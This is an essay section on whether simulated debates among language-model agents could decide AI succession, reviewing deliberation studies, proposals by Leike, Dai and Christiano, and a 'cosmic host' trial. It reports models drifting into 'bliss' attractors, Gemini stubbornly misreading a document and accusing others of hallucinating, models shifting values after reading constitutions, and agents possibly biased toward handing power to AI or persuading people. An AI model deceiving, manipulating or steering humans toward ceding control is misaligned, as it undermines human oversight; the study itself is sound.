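Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are a better example of good group judgment. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Participants often learn facts and change their views, and on some polarized policies they move closer together. A closed debate among copies of one language model lacks the surveys before and after discussion, the outside information and the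 participants with different lives.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used four such polls to judge how language models influence people. In their study, 4,088 Americans had short conversations with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policies from a set of 65 proposals, while a control group talked about travel. Among those who discussed the policies, average opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. This did not happen in the control group, so discussing the policies probably caused the similarity.

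The polls reduced the spread of opinions, while the conversations with models increased it slightly. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group, so it is weak evidence that models divide people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls but not after the conversations.

These results are encouraging about the information and arguments that models give people. They are less informative about simulated debates, because people made the final judgments and each talked to a model for only about ten minutes. Moving in the same direction as a deliberative poll also does not prove that an opinion is correct.

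The variety of agents' starting views also matters in a debate. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and had them answer survey questions as those people. The real philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. The models also overstated how much specialists in the same field agree. Training one model on an earlier survey of philosophers did not restore the missing variety.

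The method accounts for part of this gap. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so a model always gave its most likely answer. If 70 percent of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, even a perfectly informed model would have all of them accept it. Sampling the model's answers at random would restore some of the disagreement. Models also showed less variety than people in the comparison with Reddit discussions, which did not depend on this setting. A debate among simulated philosophers may therefore begin with less disagreement than the profession has, in which case a quick consensus would be weak evidence that the arguments are strong.

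## What this means for deciding AI succession by simulated debate

Several proposals would simulate human reflection, but most are about smaller questions than AI succession. None would have language models debate succession for 1,000 rounds and then act on their vote.

### Proposals to simulate reflection

Jan Leike (2023) gives the most detailed plan in *사회적 가치 도입을 위한 제안*, the Korean translation of his newsletter post *A proposal for importing society's values*. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was concerned that technology companies mostly decide on their own how chatbots should handle disputed subjects such as abortion. Under his plan, a developer collects questions on such subjects and pays people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to look up facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.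 A language model then learns to imitate what each person said, given their background. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and the software combines their conclusions, for instance by voting.

Simulated debate is attractive because it is cheap. A real panel of randomly chosen citizens can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of a million questions. Leike estimated that one dollar could pay for a simulated discussion that would take people tens of hours. He imagined a button in ChatGPT that lets a user object to an answer and have a simulated panel review it.

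Leike thinks the best measure of success is whether simulated decisions match those of real panels, though it is also the most expensive. He would keep checking some results against real people and rerun discussions with different participants to see whether the decision changes. He warns that it is hard to simulate people changing their minds, that nobody would be accountable for a bad decision, and that society should not rely too heavily on simulations for important decisions. His agents represent people's current values, so when those values change, the developer has to record new human discussions. Moral progress therefore happens no faster than it does among people. The plan does not address succession, and Leike's warnings count against using it for that.

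In *Democratic AI constitution*, an informal prototype, language models debate as representatives of groups such as liberals and environmentalists, each following a short description of what its group values. The prototype doesn't use recorded human discussions, so nothing ties these personas to what real liberals or environmentalists would say.

Some scholars of deliberative democracy, writing about ordinary policy rather than AI succession, want simulations to support citizens' panels, not replace them. Trainee moderators could practice on simulated discussions. In an epidemic, a health official could generate a discussion of quarantine rules within minutes and ask affected communities to comment on a summary within three days. These scholars would add simulated participants to a human panel only when the stakes are low. They reject letting a simulation decide policy, since citizens would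 have to defer blindly to a computer program.

In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, discusses whether people need to understand how philosophy works before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai has also suggested an approach for a civilization that has vast computing power but trusts neither its own philosophical ability nor its AI's. It could simulate thousands of different civilizations and use simple programs to count how many believe they have solved ethics and how many distinct solutions they have reached. At first nobody would read the arguments, in case some were dangerously persuasive.

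One objection to Dai's idea is that anyone who trusts an AI to pick out good philosophy from the simulations could trust it to do the philosophy directly. Dai replies that this wouldn't reveal how conclusions vary between civilizations. But the variation is informative only if the civilizations think differently. If one language model played all their inhabitants, a thousand civilizations could reach the same conclusion because of the model's attractor state. Dai's idea isn't specifically about succession, though its results could inform that decision.

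The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is interested in building AI systems that do "human-like" philosophy. As readers of his essay summarize it, he sees philosophy as extending concepts to cases unlike the ones we learned them from. He distinguishes human-like philosophy from correct philosophy, because the human way of extending concepts may not be the only one. One reader objects that an AI trained on human examples might just inherit our philosophical disagreements. An AI that does human-like philosophy might take part in a debate about succession, but Carlsmith writes about how to build it, not whether it should replace us.

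Only one of these proposals is directly about choosing a successor. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023) summarizes a thought experiment that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in 2018. People would simulate the evolution of a civilization until it was slightly less advanced than ours, check whether its members were "nice", and, if so, could hand over control to them. One sign of niceness would be a willingness to share control with civilizations that the simulated people had themselves simulated. Christiano would rather build an AI that follows human wishes, because that lets people think longer before doing anything irreversible. He treats a good successor that doesn't follow those wishes as a plan B.

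Christiano's test judges the candidates by how they behave, so it doesn't depend on a debate transcript. But the simulated civilization might pretend to be nice, and its members might suffer. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* adds that nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be to predict whether its inhabitants would stay benevolent in the more complex real world.

### The nearest trial

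An informal project, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), has come closer to testing a debate about succession. It examines whether written principles can make language models favor the norms of a "cosmic host". (ECL is a theory about cooperating with civilizations one can't contact, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that the preferences of advanced civilizations might amount to norms that humanity and its AI systems should follow. Like succession, this raises the question of whether human interests should give way to something supposedly greater. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom suggests that superintelligences built by humans could become such a host.

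The principles came from a simulated deliberation. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, describes how six delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the cosmic host, amended a list of principles for AI. The researcher decided how much weight to give the cosmic host. Language models then read the resulting document and, in 30 invented scenarios, chose between human welfare, preventing suffering and following the cosmic host, usually over three runs. The table shows how many percentage points the choices of three Claude models shifted after they read the version that gave the cosmic host 90 percent credence.

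| Model | Human welfare | Preventing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Gemini 3 Pro moved 17 points toward the cosmic host after reading the same version, and 15 points away from it after reading one with 10 percent credence. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved 12 points toward the cosmic host after reading the 90 percent version. Differences of a few points mean little with so few runs, but the larger shifts suggest that the document agents read before a succession debate could affect the result, and that the effect could differ between models.

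The project also recorded twelve conversations totaling 448 messages. In some, two copies of a Claude or Gemini model discussed Bostrom's idea for 40 turns. In others, a panel of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 talked for 24 to 60 turns.

Two copies of Claude 3 Opus started with analysis but were praising each other in flowery language by turn 19. At turn 33 they abruptly rejected this tone and soon returned to technical questions. Since they left the blissful state without outside help, it may have been a passing phase rather than an attractor. In a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, one had instructions to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host. That copy had given up the position by about turn 24, and both came to treat human oversight of AI as non-negotiable.

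A moderator asked four of the five panels a series of questions. The unmoderated panel had read the 90 percent version, but its talk of cosmic cooperation faded after about 15 turns, and from about turn 20 it mostly discussed governance. A moderated panel that had read the same version kept discussing most of the topics throughout its 30 turns.

This is weak evidence that moderation prevents drift, because it compares only two conversations. The researcher also tracked topics by counting keywords, and a question about a topic prompts answers that contain its keywords. Moderation wasn't enough in a panel that had no such document, where interest in most topics faded after about ten turns. None of the panels settled into spiritual bliss, but that may not be due to moderation or mixing models, since Anthropic found no such endings in its tests of Claude 4.5 and later models.

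Moderation also didn't make the speakers' messages more different from one another. The average embedding distance between speakers fell from 0.40–0.55 to 0.25–0.30 in the unmoderated panel. In the moderated panel it fell from about 0.3 to 0.2, then Claude's and GPT's messages diverged again. Speakers who answer the same question will write similar things, so the lower distance doesn't mean they agreed more.

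In two of the moderated panels, Gemini claimed that the shared document gave the cosmic host 90 percent credence, when it gave roughly 10. Claude and GPT corrected Gemini by quoting the document. Gemini eventually accepted the correction in one panel, but in the other it rejected it for ten turns and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The researcher couldn't reproduce this behavior later. Using different models helped expose the error, but a human reader could tell who was right because there was a document to check, and most disputes about succession have no such document.

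### Why succession is a hard case

Leike's comparison with real panels can test whether simulated people decide as real people would, but not whether either group is right, because a succession debate has no known correct answer to check against. The main appeal of a simulated long reflection is finding out what people would conclude after centuries of thought, and the comparison can't test that either, because no human panel has deliberated for that long.

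There may also be no useful feedback, since people might be unable to undo a mistaken handover once they saw its results. To see how much this raises the standard of evidence, suppose that wrongly approving succession would be 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing it for now. If *p* is the probability that approval is right, approving has the better expected outcome only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 100,

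which requires *p* to be above 99 percent. Even without any attractor, a yes from agents that judge correctly 90 percent of the time would bring someone who starts at 50 percent only to 90 percent. Two such verdicts would still give odds of only 81 to 1, and that is if the debates were independent, which debates among similar models are not.

People who favor handover would dispute the ratio of 100. An essay published by Forethought argues that even without a handover, the future is likely to go far worse than it could and human values will change dramatically over long periods, so a handover only has to be better than that. If the two mistakes were equally bad, any probability above 50 percent would be enough to justify a handover, and even weak evidence could matter. But agents can't settle the ratio before they debate, because much of the debate is about how bad it would be to lose humanity.

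The agents are also candidates for the position, or forerunners of the candidates. This would bias them toward "yes", though that is an inference, not an experimental finding. In the cosmic host trial, the bias mostly went the other way. Nearly every model ranked the cosmic host last, and Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't keep defending it even when told to. The researcher attributes this to safety training. A trained reluctance to give up human control may be a good safety feature, but either that or a trained enthusiasm would make the models' answer less informative, because people would partly be hearing what a developer had taught them to say.

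Some models also have attractor states that overlap with the subject of the debate. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers say that several Claude models drift into blissful conversations to varying degrees, and they don't know why Claude 4 models were more prone to this. Mixing models doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, that began with the nature of consciousness and escalated to "cosmic comedy".

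Nautilus' *Why are these AI chatbots blissing out* quotes Anthropic's observation that such conversations often turned to "collective consciousness". If agents in a succession debate did the same, an observer might not notice, because a future of merged minds is a legitimate topic in that debate. None of the long experiments described earlier asked agents about succession, so it is also an inference that they would do this. Spiritual bliss was much less common in Claude Opus 4 when the model had a definite task.

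### Arguments for and against

Better models are the main reason to expect simulated debates to improve. Earlier models probably could not have corrected one another's mistakes as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did, but those agents had a proof checker. Newer Claude models still got stuck when they had no task. Better models may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. Carlsmith considers this an urgent danger, since AI systems may become far better than people at predicting and controlling how people respond. If people judge the debate, they need protection from the debaters' skill at persuasion as well as from their mistakes.

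Supporters can also argue for running several short debates with fresh starts instead of one debate of 1,000 rounds. In most of the experiments described earlier, opinions changed mainly in the first few rounds, and so did accuracy when it improved. Short debates would therefore capture most of the benefit and leave less time for drift. However, this argument undermines the original reason for simulating a long reflection, because if agents do most of their useful thinking in five rounds, another 995 would not produce the equivalent of centuries of moral progress.

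A panel of different models has more chances to catch a mistake, as Claude and GPT did when Gemini misread the document. But different models share many errors and ideas, and a mixed group can end up close to whichever model changes least. Mixed panels are worth using because they cost little more than copies of one model, but organizers shouldn't count the models' agreement as several independent opinions.

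None of the 13 failed attempts to keep 1,000-round conversations varied involved a moderator or relevant new information, so they are limited evidence against simulated debate. The cosmic host trial weakly suggests that relevant documents help. When two copies of Gemini 3 Pro had only a summary of Bostrom's paper, they converged on a shared strategy for humanity that they called the "Submarine". When they had the full paper, they stayed closer to its arguments and ended in disagreement, one favoring visibility and the other concealment. There was only one conversation of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. Whoever chooses the moderator or documents can also steer the debate, for example by having the moderator keep asking about the benefits of succession.

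Human reflection drifts too. Over centuries, fashions, propaganda and powerful institutions would all affect what people came to value, and somebody would have to decide which of these influences were legitimate. Leike argues that if society does nothing now, commercial incentives may determine the values of AI systems, so an imperfect process could still be an improvement. These are good reasons to use simulations as one input, but weaker reasons to let them replace human reflection. Unlike copies of one model in a closed loop, people keep getting information from the world, and new generations keep questioning what earlier ones had settled.

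None of these improvements solves the earlier problem that most of the evidence for the remedies comes from questions with known answers. How much this matters depends on what people want from the debate.

### Three uses of a simulated debate

Finding arguments is the least demanding use of simulated debate. People can examine an argument without trusting the agent that produced it, just as they can check a proof from an unreliable mathematician. Even a debate that ends in an attractor may contain a good idea in an earlier round.

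In the cosmic host conversations, Claude Opus 4.1 pointed out that Bostrom's idea combines two different cases. Deferring to powerful aliens would mainly be a matter of prudence, whereas discovering that we live in a simulation would force us to rethink what our values refer to. In a scenario that involved the suffering of simulated minds, Qwen3-235B argued that tolerating it would undermine cosmic cooperation, because trustworthy civilizations wouldn't accept such suffering as collateral damage. Qwen used the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation to reject the answer labeled cooperative in the scenario. The version of Qwen that didn't reason before answering missed this argument. The researcher suspects that some of the models' other ideas came from science fiction, but a reader can still assess them.

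The evidence supports this use, but a list of arguments may be incomplete because separate debates tend to produce the same ideas. Organizers should therefore also ask people for arguments, and shouldn't conclude that no good objection exists just because the agents didn't find one.

Mapping disagreement is harder. The map could show which premises lead to which conclusions. For example, someone who thinks succession requires everyone's consent will reject it without that consent, however happy the successors would be. People can check such connections for themselves. Agents can help draw the map, especially if organizers change one premise at a time and rerun the discussion.

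Finding out who holds which views, and how strongly, requires evidence from real people. Simulated philosophers disagreed less than real ones, and political personas moved toward the model's own position. An opinion rare among agents may be common among people, or may belong to a group that has written little online. Leike's approach of recording real discussions and asking participants whether the model represents them fairly could reduce this problem. Until researchers test this approach on questions like succession, a simulated distribution of opinion is only a set of hypotheses to check with surveys and interviews.

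Issuing a verdict is the use of simulated debate with the weakest support. For a low-stakes, reversible decision, such as a provisional answer to a complaint about a chatbot's reply, Leike's plan is reasonable if people check a sample of the results and can overrule them. For succession, the evidence doesn't justify treating a yes as authorization, however many agents or debates produce it. A no doesn't show that succession would be wrong either, but it requires no irreversible act. An unexpected verdict can still be a reason to investigate. If models that had always opposed succession began to support it after reading a particular argument, people should examine that argument and check whether its wording or its content changed the models' position.

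### Redesigning the twelve-agent debate

In the original example, twelve copies of one model debated succession for 1,000 rounds and then voted yes. A better design would use the debate to prepare for a discussion among humans.

The organizers first replace the yes-or-no question with six narrower ones:

- Would AI successors have experiences that matter morally?
- Whose consent would succession require?
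- What would humanity lose by waiting 50 years?
- How could a handover go wrong?
- Which steps toward it could people reverse?
- What compromises are available?

The twelve agents run on four models, which the organizers chose for making different mistakes on test questions. Real people who hold the relevant views write the personas. A farmer who opposes succession, for instance, explains why in a page or two, then reads what the farmer agent writes and corrects any misrepresentation of those reasons. Each agent answers all six questions privately before any discussion.

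Each question then gets four rounds. At 300 words per message, that comes to 14,400 words per question and 86,400 for all six, about as long as a book. People can read all of that themselves, whereas they would have needed another AI to summarize the 3.6 million words of the original transcript.

After each question, the agents start again with only the source documents and a shared record. The record lists every argument, the best reply to it, and the evidence that would settle the matter. Any agent can add an entry, but only the two human moderators can mark an objection as answered. One moderator leans toward succession and the other against, and both must agree. Even if an agent writes "we have settled the consent problem", the farmer's objection stays open until the moderators have seen the argument that supposedly settled it.

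Suppose the engineer again writes that AI successors would be "gardeners of the stars", and the farmer praises the phrase. When a moderator asks the engineer to restate it as a claim, the engineer says that AI systems could bring life to places humans can't reach. The judge replies that this is a reason to send AI systems to distant stars, not to give them the Earth. That leads the agents to a compromise like one in the Forethought essay, in which current human values govern the region around us and AI systems pursue the greatest possible value far away. The farmer asks who would enforce the boundary in a million years. Nobody has a good answer, so the moderators record the question as open and ask a human expert on treaties to write two pages about it for the next round.

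The organizers repeat the procedure about ten times, changing the speaking order, the wording and the model behind each persona. They also apply the tests from the previous section, such as removing a decisive argument and planting questions with known answers. In one more run, they make the successor a distant human society, as suggested earlier. If the agents leave the subject much sooner when the successors are AIs, the organizers know to be especially careful with what the agents say about consciousness in those debates.

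The agents don't vote on succession. The organizers publish the private answers from before and after each discussion, each labeled with the model's name, as information about the models. The main product is the record of arguments, open questions and points on which people with different values would disagree.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens then reads the record, questions human experts and can send the agents back to work on anything that seems weak or missing. The panel may recommend waiting. If it favors going further, it can propose a reversible step, such as letting AI systems run one public institution for two years while humans keep the power to dismiss them. Before the trial, the agents predict how it will go and state what would count as a failure. Afterward, people can compare those predictions with what happened. The comparison would show which agents' factual claims about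 handover deserve more trust, though it wouldn't settle whether AI should succeed humanity.
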